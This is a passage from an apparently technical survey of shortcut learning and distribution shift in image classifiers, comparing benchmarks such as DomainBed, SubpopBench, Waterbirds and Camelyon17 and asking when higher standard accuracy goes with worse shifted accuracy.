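Before DFR, researchers had published dozens of methods for domain generalisation, which means training on several sources of data and testing on a source that the network has never seen. However, they had used different networks and different ways of tuning. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) put ordinary training and eight specialised methods, including group DRO, through the same procedure on the seven datasets of their test suite, DomainBed. They tried 20 random settings for every method and held-out source, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

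Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as the specialised methods, averaging 67.0% on unseen sources against 67.2% for the best of them. It also beat the best results they could find in earlier papers on four common datasets, for example 67.5% against 65.5% on Office-Home. They suspect that a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning explain the improvement over earlier results, but note that the older methods might have improved with the same changes.

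DomainBed includes Colored MNIST, where the shortcut is planted, and five datasets whose sources differ for natural reasons, so the two kinds of data can be compared within one study. (The five may or may not contain harmful shortcuts.) The table gives accuracy on unseen sources for ordinary training and four of the specialised methods. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is designed to find features on which the same last layer works best in every training source. CORAL and MMD push the features from different sources to have similar statistics. The last two columns come from tuning on images from the test source, which a real user could not do.

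| Method | Colored MNIST, tuned on training sources | Five natural datasets, tuned on training sources | Colored MNIST, tuned on test source | Five natural datasets, tuned on test source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.0% | 63.8% | 58.5% | 65.3% |
| IRM | 51.8% | 62.5% | 70.2% | 63.2% |
| Group DRO | 52.0% | 61.8% | 61.2% | 63.9% |
| MMD | 51.8% | 63.6% | 63.4% | 64.9% |
| CORAL | 51.7% | 64.1% | 57.6% | 65.6% |

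On Colored MNIST, the planted dataset, IRM beat ordinary training by nearly 12 points, but only when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned it on the test source. On the five natural datasets, it did about 2 points worse than ordinary training. CORAL ranked last of the nine methods on Colored MNIST but had the highest average on the natural datasets. Across the nine methods, the rank correlation between the last two columns is −0.64, so methods that ranked higher in one tended to rank lower in the other.

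That figure isn't strong evidence of a true reversal, because with nine methods it falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The methods' averages on the natural sets also differ by less than 3 points, and most of the deficit for IRM and group DRO comes from one dataset, DomainNet. Group DRO was also at a disadvantage because DomainBed treated each source as a group, whereas the groups on Waterbirds are defined by the shortcut. Still, the results make it hard to argue that a win on Colored MNIST predicts a win on the natural sets.

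Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method is incomplete unless it states how to choose its settings. Every way of choosing them assumes something about how the new data relate to the old. On Colored MNIST, using colour improves accuracy on the training sources, so tuning on them favours networks that will fail at test.

### Twenty methods on twelve datasets

Unlike DomainBed, SubpopBench focuses on changes in group proportions, as in Waterbirds. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (*Change is Hard*, 2023) built it from 12 datasets of photographs, chest X-rays and text, and trained more than 10,000 models. They count 20 methods, including ordinary training, while Bell and colleagues, who later reused the suite, count 22.

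Yang and colleagues describe an image x by its core features, which identify the object, and an attribute a, such as the background. Bayes' rule then splits the probability of a label y into three factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{core} \mid y)}{P(x_{core})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{core})}{P(a \mid x_{core})} \cdot P(y)$$

The middle factor contains the shortcut. Suppose a Waterbirds classifier can see only the background. In the training data, 95.0% of waterbirds appear over water, compared with 25.9% of all birds, so a water background multiplies the probability of "waterbird" by 95.0/25.9, or 3.67. Waterbirds make up 23.2% of the training images, so a water background raises that probability from 23.2% to about 85%. In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so the multiplier should be 1.

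The last factor, P(y), can also mislead a network if some classes are rare in training. An attribute may be rare without being tied to any label, or may be missing from the training data. Yang and colleagues separated these cases because they expected methods to perform differently on them. To see which part of a network matters, they rebalanced the training data either for the last layer alone or for the features beneath it. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy compared with ordinary training.

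| What changes between training and test | Last layer rebalanced | Features rebalanced |
|---|---|---|
| An attribute tied to the label (a shortcut) | +8.1 points | −0.3 |
| Some classes rare in training | +11.9 points | −0.2 |
| Some attributes rare in training | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Some attributes absent from training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Retraining the last layer, as DFR does, helps with shortcuts and rare classes. It does not help when test images have attributes that were absent from training, and Yang and colleagues found that the published methods did no better in that case. Photographs from a new country or website often have such attributes, so a method could do well on Waterbirds and still not help with them. However, only three of the 12 datasets include unseen attributes, so this finding rests on few cases.

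Worst-group accuracy can also rise while other measures get worse. On CelebA, group DRO raised it from 62.6% to 89.0%, but precision for the least reliable class (the share of images given that label that belong to it) fell from 76.4% to 61.5%. Yang and colleagues found the same trade-off on other datasets. In a hospital, a model like this could miss fewer patients in a neglected group but raise many more false alarms.

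### The reversal between Waterbirds and NICO++

Bell and colleagues used Yang and colleagues' published scores to check whether the same methods did best on different datasets. Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA agreed only mildly, and scores on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. NICO++ contains photographs of 60 kinds of objects, plants and animals in six contexts, such as grass, water or dim light. DFR ranked first on Waterbirds and second worst on NICO++. Scores varied among methods by about the same amount on both datasets, so the disagreement isn't just because one test was too easy or too hard to tell the methods apart.

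But the reversal depends on the group labels. Bell and colleagues used results from runs in which Yang and colleagues gave the methods all the group labels and chose settings by test-set accuracy. Yang and colleagues also ran the methods without any group labels, in which case DFR balances classes instead of groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy with and without group labels.

| Method | Waterbirds, with labels | Waterbirds, without | CelebA, with labels | CelebA, without | NICO++, with labels | NICO++, without |
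|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1% | 69.1% | 62.6% | 57.6% | 37.6% | 35.0% |
| Group DRO | 78.6% | 73.1% | 89.0% | 68.3% | 37.8% | 31.1% |
| DFR | 91.0% | 89.0% | 90.4% | 73.7% | 23.7% | 38.0% |
| ReSample (draws rare groups more often) | 77.7% | 70.0% | 87.4% | 74.1% | 40.0% | 30.6% |

Without group labels, DFR was the best method on both Waterbirds and NICO++. It probably failed with labels on NICO++ because that dataset has 360 groups (60 classes in six contexts), some with few or no training images. A sample with equal numbers from each group would leave very little data for training the last layer. DFR's average accuracy on NICO++ was also lower than that of ordinary training (75.6% versus 84.5%), which fits this explanation.

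The reversal occurs with more than one network. Yang and colleagues compared DFR with ordinary training on 11 combinations of network design and pretraining. With group labels, DFR raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in all 11. On NICO++ it lowered accuracy in eight, made no difference in two and raised it in one. Without group labels, DFR raised accuracy on NICO++ in three combinations, lowered it in six and made no difference in two.

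NICO++ rankings are also noisy. Many scores are simple fractions such as 40.0%, 33.3% and 25.0%, sometimes identical across repeated runs, as expected if the worst group has only a handful of test images. In that case, one more correct answer can move a method up several places in the ranking.

### Three requirements for a benchmark

Bell and colleagues argue that some benchmarks disagree because they do not measure resistance to shortcuts at all. They set three requirements for a valid one:

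- Ordinary training must fail on it. Some groups must do clearly worse than others, which they measure by the standard deviation of accuracy across groups. They call this ERM failure.
- It must tell methods apart. They measure this by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods and call it discriminative power.
- It must agree with similar benchmarks and disagree with dissimilar ones, which they call convergent validity.

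The last requirement needs a measure of similarity, and for this they introduce a statistic, K. They train one network in the ordinary way and another with a reweighted loss, in which an image counts more if its group is small, so that relying on the shortcut costs more. Then they compare how much probability the two networks give to the correct labels in the worst test group:

$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{correct labels of the worst group} \mid \text{reweighted network})}{P(\text{correct labels of the worst group} \mid \text{ordinary network})}$$

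Suppose the worst group has three images. The ordinary network gives the correct labels probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, and the reweighted network gives them 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5. The products are 0.04 and 0.20, so K is the natural logarithm of their ratio (5), about 1.6 in total or 0.54 per image. A high K means the network does much better on the worst group once training discourages the shortcut, so the shortcut was a large part of the difficulty. A K near zero means discouraging the shortcut made little difference, and a negative K means discouraging it hurt performance. The published values run from −0.47 to 2.39. They are probably averages per image, because a sum over a whole test group would usually be much larger.

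Bell and colleagues prefer K to a simple measure of how strongly attribute and label go together, because a shortcut matters only if the network can use it. For example, a network that sees coloured digits in grey can't exploit even a strong correlation between colour and label. As they intended, K rose when they tied the backgrounds in Waterbirds more closely to the labels or added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. Replacing the reweighted network with one trained by group DRO gave almost the same values of K, with a correlation of 0.97. K became less reliable when they corrupted the group labels.

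Each benchmark's convergent validity score is the slope of a fitted line that shows how steeply its agreement with the other benchmarks falls as the difference in K grows. Waterbirds has a score of 0.41 and a K of 1.32, while CelebA has a K of 2.39. The line therefore predicts that Waterbirds' correlation with CelebA will be about 0.44 lower than its correlation with a benchmark that has the same K as Waterbirds.

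Bell and colleagues reran the methods on these datasets and on two of their own. Citybirds is built like Waterbirds but uses city and country backgrounds. Animals vs. Plants mixes photographs from Asia and Europe, a difference that networks can hardly detect, so it has no usable shortcut. The table leaves out NICO++, which has a K of −0.47.

| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups, ordinary training | Spread across methods | Convergent validity | Best method | Its worst-group accuracy |
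|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 | LISA | 86.98% |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 | ReWeight | 90.50% |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 | DFR | 87.78% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 | CBLoss | 75.08% |
| CivilComments (text) | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 | Group DRO | 72.53% |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 | LISA | 71.09% |
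| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors) | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 | ReSample | 80.00% |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 | CRT | 78.22% |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 | Group DRO | 91.75% |
| MultiNLI (text) | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 | Group DRO | 75.58% |

ImageNetBG met none of the three requirements. Its images come from ImageNet-9, the collection used to measure the background gap by swapping backgrounds. In SubpopBench, however, the images have no background labels, so the methods can only balance classes. The result is a reason not to rank these methods on ImageNetBG, but it has little bearing on the background-swapping test. MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants failed only on convergent validity. The cut-offs are a matter of judgement. Bell and colleagues accept MetaShift, where scores differ by 2.95 points across methods, but reject ImageNetBG,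 where they differ by 2.16.

In this table, LISA, which trains on blends of pairs of images, replaces DFR as the best method on Waterbirds. Bell and colleagues used the same suite as Yang and colleagues but chose each method's settings on validation images instead of test images, which may have been enough to change the order. A statement such as "DFR is best on Waterbirds" therefore describes a result under one tuning procedure.

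### Choosing a method by the nearest benchmark

Based on this analysis, Bell and colleagues propose that practitioners compute K for a new dataset, find the valid benchmark with the closest K, and use the method that performs best there. They compared this with two alternatives: choosing the method with the best average on all benchmarks (group DRO) and choosing the method with the best average on valid benchmarks (ReSample). The table shows the worst-group accuracy of the chosen method on each test dataset.

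| Test dataset | Best on all benchmarks (group DRO) | Best on valid benchmarks (ReSample) | Best on the nearest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.22% | 85.37% | 87.41% (CBLoss, from CheXpert) |
| CheXpert | 71.82% | 74.21% | 73.95% (ReWeight, from Citybirds) |
| Citybirds | 89.46% | 88.16% | 88.52% (LISA, from Waterbirds) |
| Colored MNIST | 70.83% | 70.99% | 71.09% (LISA, from Waterbirds) |
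| MetaShift | 75.90% | 80.00% | 72.31% (LISA, from Colored MNIST) |
| NICO++ | 33.33% | 35.56% | 35.56% (ReSample, from MetaShift) |
| Waterbirds | 84.79% | 85.57% | 86.68% (ReWeight, from Citybirds) |
| Dollar Street | 58.65% | 58.81% | 59.25% (Focal, from NICO++) |

The recipe gave the best result on five of the eight datasets, counting the tie on NICO++, but the gains were small, and on MetaShift it scored 7.7 points lower than ReSample. Averaged over all eight datasets, ReSample scores 72.3%, the recipe 71.8% and group DRO 71.5%. Without MetaShift, the recipe leads ReSample by about half a point. Because removing one dataset reverses their order, these results can't establish which of the two is better.

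Waterbirds and Citybirds have the same birds, group sizes and K, so if winning on one dataset predicts winning on another, it should do so here. LISA won on Waterbirds, but on Citybirds it trailed ReWeight, the winner, by 2 points and also lost to group DRO. ReWeight came within 0.3 points of LISA on Waterbirds. The same methods did well on both datasets, but the best method differed, and the top place often depends on differences too small to matter.

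Dollar Street is the closest of the eight to a practical problem. It contains household photographs from around the world, and Bell and colleagues used 42 kinds of object, with regions as the groups. Earlier studies had found that image models do worse on homes outside the West. The recipe scored 59.25%, 0.6 points above the usual practice of averaging over all benchmarks (58.65%), and the third strategy scored 58.81%. The 0.6-point difference could easily come from chance variation between training runs. The comparison also has no score for ordinary training, so it is unclear whether any of the three methods improved on it.

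Dollar Street also has a low K, which suggests that shortcuts are not the main difficulty there. For instance, objects may look different in different regions, and reweighting groups can't teach a network to recognise a kind of stove that rarely appears in its training data. Bell and colleagues draw the same inference and question whether methods designed against shortcuts are suited to reducing a Western bias. K may be more useful for this kind of diagnosis than for choosing a method. A practitioner with group labels can compute it by training two networks, and a value near zero is a reason not to spend weeks comparing mitigation methods.

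### Agreement with benchmarks and agreement with the world

Convergent validity compares benchmarks only with one another, so they can all agree and still predict real failures poorly. The result also depends on which benchmarks are included. Waterbirds and Citybirds share the top score of 0.41, but Bell and colleagues built Citybirds as a copy of Waterbirds. The two have the same K and were almost certain to agree, which probably raises both scores. The test was meant to check the method, and the copy should count as little evidence that Waterbirds measures something that occurs in ordinary photographs. Testing that would require ranking methods on data where someone has independently shown that a shortcut causes errors.

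Real data also rarely come with group labels. Bell and colleagues gave every method group labels throughout. Group DRO uses them to train the whole network, DFR uses them to train the last layer, and ordinary training can use them only to choose settings. Their ranking therefore favours methods that make the most of the labels. When Yang and colleagues withheld the labels, DFR fell from 90.4% to 73.7% on CelebA and group DRO from 89.0% to 68.3%, while ordinary training fell only from 62.6% to 57.6%. Most of group DRO's advantage over ordinary training on CelebA therefore depended on the labels.

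Without group labels, a good rule for choosing settings becomes more important. Yang and colleagues found that choosing the model with the highest worst-class accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by only 1.8 points on average, compared with choosing it on the test set. Choosing by overall accuracy lowered it by 15.0 points. Checking worst-class accuracy is an easy precaution, but it can't reveal a shortcut that harms part of every class equally.

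Even when group labels exist, they may describe the wrong groups. *Avoiding Spurious Correlations* (Nguyen, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) reports that the group labels in standard benchmarks do not capture all the shortcuts in the data, and that the validation sets used for tuning rest on assumptions that are unrealistic outside research. A method that balances the labelled groups will then leave an unlabelled shortcut in place. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) similarly finds that DFR could raise worst-group accuracy on medical data, but the resulting models remained susceptible to shortcuts.

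In the SubpopBench experiments, pretraining on more images helped more consistently across datasets than any mitigation method. With ordinary training, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet scored 51.2% on the worst Waterbirds group and 20.0% on the worst NICO++ group. Pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21K raised these scores to 69.9% and 48.0%, and pretraining on 3.6 billion Instagram images raised them to 82.7% and 50.0%. On chest X-rays the same changes raised accuracy only from 40.4% to 48.7%, while DFR with the ImageNet network reached 70.1%. Instagram has many photographs of birds and everyday objects and presumably few X-rays, so a company with ordinary photographs should probably try a better pretrained network before a mitigation method, and a hospital may need both.

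## When does higher standard accuracy go with worse shifted accuracy?

Choosing a network or a mitigation method by its standard accuracy makes sense if models with higher standard accuracy also do better on shifted data. The accuracy-on-the-line finding suggests that they usually do. But a shortcut that stops working under shift should reverse the pattern, because relying on it raises standard accuracy and lowers shifted accuracy.

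### What a reversed shortcut does to the line

Consider a task like Colored MNIST, where a classifier can go by a digit's shape or by its colour. Suppose shape gives the right answer for 75% of images everywhere, while colour gives the right answer for 85% of images like those in the training set and 10% of images after the shift. If a classifier follows colour on a random fraction w of the images and shape on the rest, then

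$$\mathrm{standard} = 0.75 + 0.10w, \qquad \mathrm{shifted} = 0.75 - 0.65w$$

| Share of images on which the classifier follows colour | Standard accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 75% |
| 25% | 77.5% | 58.8% |
| 50% | 80% | 42.5% |
| 100% | 85% | 10% |

Shifted accuracy falls by 6.5 points for each one-point gain in standard accuracy. Choosing the classifier with the highest standard accuracy therefore means choosing the one that uses only colour.

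The line slopes downwards only if the shortcut predicts the label more accurately than the real feature in training and less accurately after the shift. If colour were right for only 70% of training images, standard accuracy would be 0.75 − 0.05w. A classifier that followed colour more often would then do worse on both tests, so the points would form a rising line even though the shortcut is harmful.

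The models also have to differ mainly in how much they use the shortcut. Suppose two classifiers both follow colour on 20% of images, but one gets 70% of shapes right and the other 80%. Their standard accuracies are 73% and 81%, and their shifted accuracies are 58% and 66%. The second classifier is more accurate on both tests, although both lose 15 points under the shift because they follow colour. A rising line therefore doesn't rule out a harmful shortcut, since the models may all rely on it to about the same degree.

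### A survey that found no falling line

Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, compared standard and shifted accuracy on many more datasets than earlier studies had. They formed 172 pairs from 36 datasets, using one dataset in each pair for training and the other, which had the same classes, for the shifted test. They fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks of nine architectures and tested more than 31,000 of the resulting models. They retrained either the whole network or only the last layer, on anywhere from ten images per class to the full training set.

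They found four patterns.

| Pattern | Example (training source, then shifted test) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | Clip art, then sketches | Both accuracies rise together |
| Vertical line | Sketches, then photographs | Networks with nearly equal standard accuracy differ widely under shift |
| Flat line near zero | Infographics, then quick drawings | Every network fails under shift |
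| Cloud | Wildlife photographs from one location, then another | The two accuracies are hardly related |

Wenzel and colleagues never found a trend of shifted accuracy falling as standard accuracy rose. They concluded that maximising standard accuracy is still a good strategy, even where it doesn't predict shifted accuracy well. In some cases, shifted accuracy varied widely among networks with nearly the same standard accuracy. Standard accuracy was usually close to 100% in these cases, so the ordinary test might have been too easy to separate good networks from bad ones. Wenzel and colleagues doubt this, because the same designs should then have done best under every shift, but the ranking looked largely random from one pair of datasets to the next.

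The survey also supports the earlier finding that altered images are a poor substitute for natural shift. Wenzel and colleagues ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that explain many correlated scores. One factor covered standard accuracy and accuracy on corrupted and adversarial images, while a separate factor appeared only in scores on shifted data. The best predictor of accuracy on one shifted dataset was accuracy on other shifted datasets for the same task.

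### The charge of biased model selection

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that the choice of models led earlier studies to miss cases where shifted accuracy falls as standard accuracy rises. Most of these studies varied the network design, and different designs may learn much the same features. Many also kept only well-trained models. Wenzel and colleagues, for instance, ran a large search over learning rates and training lengths, then kept four combinations that included the best performers for each design. In the colour example, the models in such a collection may vary widely in how well they recognise shape but little in how much they rely on colour.

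Teney and colleagues tested this on Camelyon17, the tumour-detection dataset on which Miller and colleagues had found no line. They proceeded as follows:

1. They took ten networks of one design (DenseNet-121) that the dataset's makers had trained from different random starting points, and froze everything except the last layer.
2. They retrained the last layer in the ordinary way for one to ten passes through the data, with ten random seeds for each network. This gave 1,000 classifiers.
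3. They repeated the retraining with a method that trains 24 copies of the last layer at once and penalises them for using the same features. This gave 24,000 more.
4. They plotted standard against shifted accuracy separately for each of the ten networks.

The penalty in the third step works through gradients. If h is the list of features that the frozen network extracts from an image and gᵢ is the i-th copy of the last layer, the gradient of gᵢ with respect to h measures how strongly each feature affects that copy's answer. The training objective is

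$$L = L_{class} + \lambda \sum_{x}\sum_{i<j} \nabla_h g_i(h) \cdot \nabla_h g_j(h)$$

where the first term is the usual classification loss and λ is a weight, here 10. With two features, copies that both depend only on the first have gradients of (1, 0) and (1, 0), and their dot product adds 1 to the penalty. If one copy depends on the first feature and the other on the second, the dot product is 0. Teney and colleagues chose the number of copies and the weight to produce a wide range of standard accuracies.

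For nearly all of the ten networks, more passes of ordinary training raised standard accuracy and lowered accuracy at the new hospital. The diverse classifiers extended this trend. Across them, shifted accuracy first rose with standard accuracy and then fell, so the best classifier for the new hospital was not the best one on familiar slides. When Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together, keeping only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes, the falling trend disappeared and the points formed a vertical line, as in the survey by Wenzel and colleagues.

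Selection can therefore hide a trade-off between standard and shifted accuracy, but the trade-off is small under ordinary training. The close-up plots for ordinary classifiers, which use a second set of shifted images, span only about two points on each axis. Differences between the starting networks are much larger. The plots for one network cover shifted accuracies from 65% to 90%, and those for another from 45% to 70%. A hospital would gain far more from checking several networks on its own slides than from stopping one network's training early. The larger trade-off depends on a method designed to produce unusual classifiers, and Teney and colleagues applied it only to last layers because using it on whole networks takes a lot of computation. They also note that the leading methods on Camelyon17, which build in knowledge of the task, do better on both tests than any of their classifiers.

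This criticism applies less to Miller and colleagues, who included partially trained networks in their CIFAR-10 collection. Those networks showed no trade-off between standard and shifted accuracy under the mild shift to CIFAR-10.2.

Selection also affects comparisons of mitigation methods. Teney and colleagues point to a study that tuned each method for maximum standard accuracy on a new shortcut benchmark, Spawrious. The study reported no correlation, positive or negative, between standard and shifted accuracy. But every method had a standard accuracy of 98% to 99%, and a correlation would have been very hard to detect in such a narrow range.

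### Five more datasets

Teney and colleagues then trained common model designs on five other datasets without the diversity method. They used ordinary training and standard alternatives, such as balancing the classes or blending pairs of examples, and recorded standard and shifted accuracy after every pass through the training data. In a supplement responding to reviewers, they say they chose the datasets without knowing which patterns would appear.

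| Dataset | Task | Shifted test | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Worst group | Inverse |
| Scientific abstracts (WildTime) | Subject category, 172 classes | Different time period | Inverse, within and between methods |
| CivilComments | Toxic or harmless comments | Worst group | Inverse when the whole network is retrained, barely so for the last layer alone |
| Yearbook portraits (WildTime) | Male or female | Different time period | Mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models |
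| Hospital records (WildTime) | Early readmission | Different time period | Mostly positive |

Teney and colleagues count four of the five datasets as inverse, but the four don't all show the same problem. Two of them use worst-group accuracy as the shifted score, where some trade-off is likely because methods that help a small group often make more mistakes on the large ones. On the abstracts, some subject categories may have become more or less common over time, so a method that balances the classes could gain on one period and lose on another even without a shortcut. Of the six datasets including Camelyon17, only two are image datasets without a planted correlation that show any inverse pattern, and the pattern is slight on the yearbook portraits.

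Teney and colleagues also list cases from other researchers' results, including a subset of CIFAR images, found by Kaplun and colleagues, on which more accurate networks do worse. A test set can contain such a subset even when accuracy on the whole set rises with standard accuracy.

### A shortcut that only gets noisier

In the colour example, the shortcut reverses. Teney and colleagues use a linear model to show that a milder change can be enough. A model has to predict a number y, and environment e is either the training source or the shifted one. With one shortcut feature, the data follow

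$$y = \gamma^\top x_{inv} + \varepsilon, \qquad x_{spu} = y + \alpha_e\,\eta$$

The features in x_inv have the same relation to y in every environment. The shortcut x_spu is y plus noise, and only the amount of noise, αₑ, changes between environments. Teney and colleagues prove that adding such a shortcut to a linear regression lowers its error on the training source and, if αₑ changes enough, raises its error after the shift.

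Suppose ε and η both have variance 1. A regression that uses only x_inv then has a mean squared error of 1 in both environments. If the shortcut's noise has a variance of 0.25 in training, the best regression puts a weight of 0.8 on the shortcut and 0.2 on the prediction from x_inv, and its training error is 0.2² × 1 + 0.8² × 0.25 = 0.2. If the noise variance rises to 4 after the shift, the error becomes 0.04 + 0.64 × 4 = 2.6, which is worse than ignoring the shortcut. Under a milder shift, the shortcut still helps as long as its noise variance stays below 1.5, six times its training level.

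Teney and colleagues order the patterns by the size of the shift, from a rising line for the mildest shifts, through vertical lines and clouds, to a falling line and finally no transfer. They call this ordering informal. The pattern also depends on how much the models already rely on the features that change.

### The moon shape

Researchers can directly vary the strength of the shortcut in datasets with a planted correlation. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 networks on each of six datasets, with one network for each combination of five designs, five learning rates, five batch sizes and four training lengths. In three of the datasets (Waterbirds, cats and dogs from MetaShift, and a modified CIFAR-10), the context correlated with the label. In the other three, one context was rare but had no link to the label.

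They divided the test images by context, such as indoors and outdoors, into a majority group and a minority group. In their typical set-up, the majority makes up 90% of the training data and half of the shifted test. If M and m are a network's accuracies on the two groups, then

$$\mathrm{standard} = 0.9M + 0.1m, \qquad \mathrm{shifted} = 0.5M + 0.5m$$

If a change in training raises majority accuracy M from 80% to 84% and lowers minority accuracy m from 70% to 64%, standard accuracy rises from 79% to 82% and shifted accuracy falls from 75% to 74%. This happens when minority accuracy falls by more than majority accuracy rises, but by less than nine times as much. If minority accuracy falls by less than majority accuracy rises, standard and shifted accuracy both rise, so neither shows the minority's loss.

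When Liang and colleagues plotted minority accuracy (m) against majority accuracy (M), the networks lay close to a single curve, which they call a moon shape. On the datasets with a planted correlation, along part of the curve, networks that did better on the majority did worse on the minority. Past a turning point, the two accuracies rose together. The probit transform, which usually straightens such plots, left these curves bent but straightened those for the three datasets without a planted correlation.

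The best evidence that the planted correlation causes the bend comes from the modified CIFAR-10. The task was to tell birds and planes (air) from horses and cars (land), and the context was whether the object is an animal or a vehicle. Liang and colleagues kept the training set at 10,000 images, with 5,000 in each class and 6,000 vehicles, and changed only how strongly class and context were correlated. The curve bent more as the correlation got stronger.

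Their theoretical explanation of the curve, however, does not require a network to use the context at all. They assume that an image contains no information about its context beyond what its class implies. The difference in accuracy between the two groups is then

$$\mathrm{gap} = \frac{P(Y{=}1)\,P(Y{=}0)}{P(Z{=}1)\,P(Z{=}0)}\;|\pi_1 - \pi_0|\;|\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{TNR}|$$

Y is the class, Z is 1 for the majority context and 0 for the minority, π₁ and π₀ are the shares of each class found in the majority context, and TPR and TNR are the network's accuracies on the two classes. Suppose there are equal numbers of cats and dogs, and 88% of the cats but only 12% of the dogs are indoors. A network that classifies 98% of cats and 70% of dogs correctly is 94.6% accurate indoors and 73.4% accurate outdoors, a gap of 21.3 points by the formula, even if it doesn't use the background. A network that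 classifies 90% of each class correctly has no gap.

A moon shape can therefore arise because networks differ in which classes they favour or in how much they rely on the background. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Liang and colleagues changed the training data but kept the test images fixed, so a changing mix of classes in the test groups can't explain why the curve bent further. The networks in that experiment were probably responding to the planted correlation.

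On MetaShift, networks trained with IRM, group DRO and a related method also formed a moon shape. The curve also makes the label-free check based on agreement between networks less reliable. On the datasets with a planted correlation, that check overestimated accuracy, probably because networks that share a shortcut agree when they are wrong.

### Fitting wrong labels

A planted correlation doesn't always make shifted accuracy fall as standard accuracy rises. Sanyal and colleagues planted one in fMoW satellite images by choosing training images so that 90% followed a fixed pairing of world region and label. Their shifted test set was the original fMoW test images, which come from a later period. They trained about 400 networks with different designs, widths and training settings, and in some runs gave training images a wrong label with a probability of 0.5.

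| Training condition | Relation between standard and shifted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Region linked to label, clean labels, network fits every label | Positive |
| Region linked to label, noisy labels, network fits every label | Negative |
| Region linked to label, noisy labels, network doesn't fit every label | Positive, but weaker |
| Region not linked to label, noisy labels | Almost none |

Higher standard accuracy went with lower shifted accuracy only when the region was linked to the label, the labels were noisy, and the networks fitted the noisy labels exactly. Stopping training early, penalising large weights more heavily or using narrower networks made the relation positive again. On Colored MNIST, Sanyal and colleagues trained small networks of different widths until the networks made no training errors. The relation was positive when few labels were wrong and became negative as the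 share of wrong labels increased.

One proposed explanation is that a network can't fit a wrong label using the features that identify the object, so it relies on incidental details of the mislabelled image. This does little harm on similar data, but when a shift changes those details, the network's predictions change too. More training data makes this worse because it adds more wrong labels to memorise. In a simulation with a linear classifier and 20% of the labels flipped, adding training data raised standard accuracy and lowered shifted accuracy.

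They also prove a bound for linear classifiers. Suppose a classifier uses n irrelevant features, with weights between τ and M in size, and the shift pushes these features against the weights by an average of g. If C is the largest score that the classifier gives any image it labels positive and σ measures how much the push varies, the probability that the shift flips such an answer is at least

$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{n\,(\tau g - C/n)^2}{2\sigma^2 M^2}\right)$$

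With τ = M = σ = 1, g = 0.5 and C = 20, this is 22% for 50 irrelevant features and 99% for 100. Doubling the number of memorised details can therefore make a classifier much more fragile.

The bound makes the strong assumption that the shift opposes the classifier's weights. In the simulation, Sanyal and colleagues built the shift from the trained classifier itself, moving each irrelevant feature in the direction opposite to its weight. Higher standard accuracy went with lower shifted accuracy when the shift was within 45 degrees of that worst direction, and the relation became more positive as the angle approached 90. With 300 features, a random direction would typically be about 87 degrees away. There is no reason to expect a new camera or hospital to cause a shift that opposes one network's weights in particular, although the shift may well oppose a shortcut that all the networks have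 learned. The satellite experiment is better evidence because its shifted images are real, but half its training labels were wrong.

### How common is the inverse pattern in natural data?

No one has a reliable estimate of how often higher standard accuracy goes with worse shifted accuracy. Wenzel and colleagues found no such pattern in 172 pairs of datasets, but their choice of models may have hidden some cases. Teney and colleagues report that such cases exist but say it is difficult to estimate how often they occur. The clearest natural example in images is Camelyon17. None of these studies reports a clear case across a whole test set of photographs of everyday objects, so the pattern is probably uncommon there or too weak to notice among differences in the models' general ability.

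On both Camelyon17 and data with planted shortcuts, standard and shifted accuracy rise together over one range of models and move in opposite directions over another. This similarity doesn't show that the cause is the same. Teney and colleagues do not identify which feature of the slides helps at the familiar hospitals and misleads at the new one, so the drop in shifted accuracy on Camelyon17 could come from a shortcut, memorised details or something else.

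A team with a few hundred labelled images from the new source can check for this pattern by measuring accuracy on them after each pass through the training data and plotting each run separately. If shifted accuracy falls while standard accuracy is still rising, the team should use the new images to decide when to stop training. But a few hundred images are too few to reliably detect a fall of one or two points, which is about how much shifted accuracy fell during ordinary training on Camelyon17.

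## Do the natural-shift benchmarks contain harmful shortcuts at all?

Researchers have rarely found a natural test set of everyday photographs on which more accurate networks do worse. This may be because shortcuts do little harm outside artificial data, or because the shortcuts networks learn still work on the natural test sets in common use. If the second explanation is right, scores on a planted-correlation dataset could not predict results on those test sets, however well they measured reliance on the shortcut.

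### A shortcut that still works after the shift

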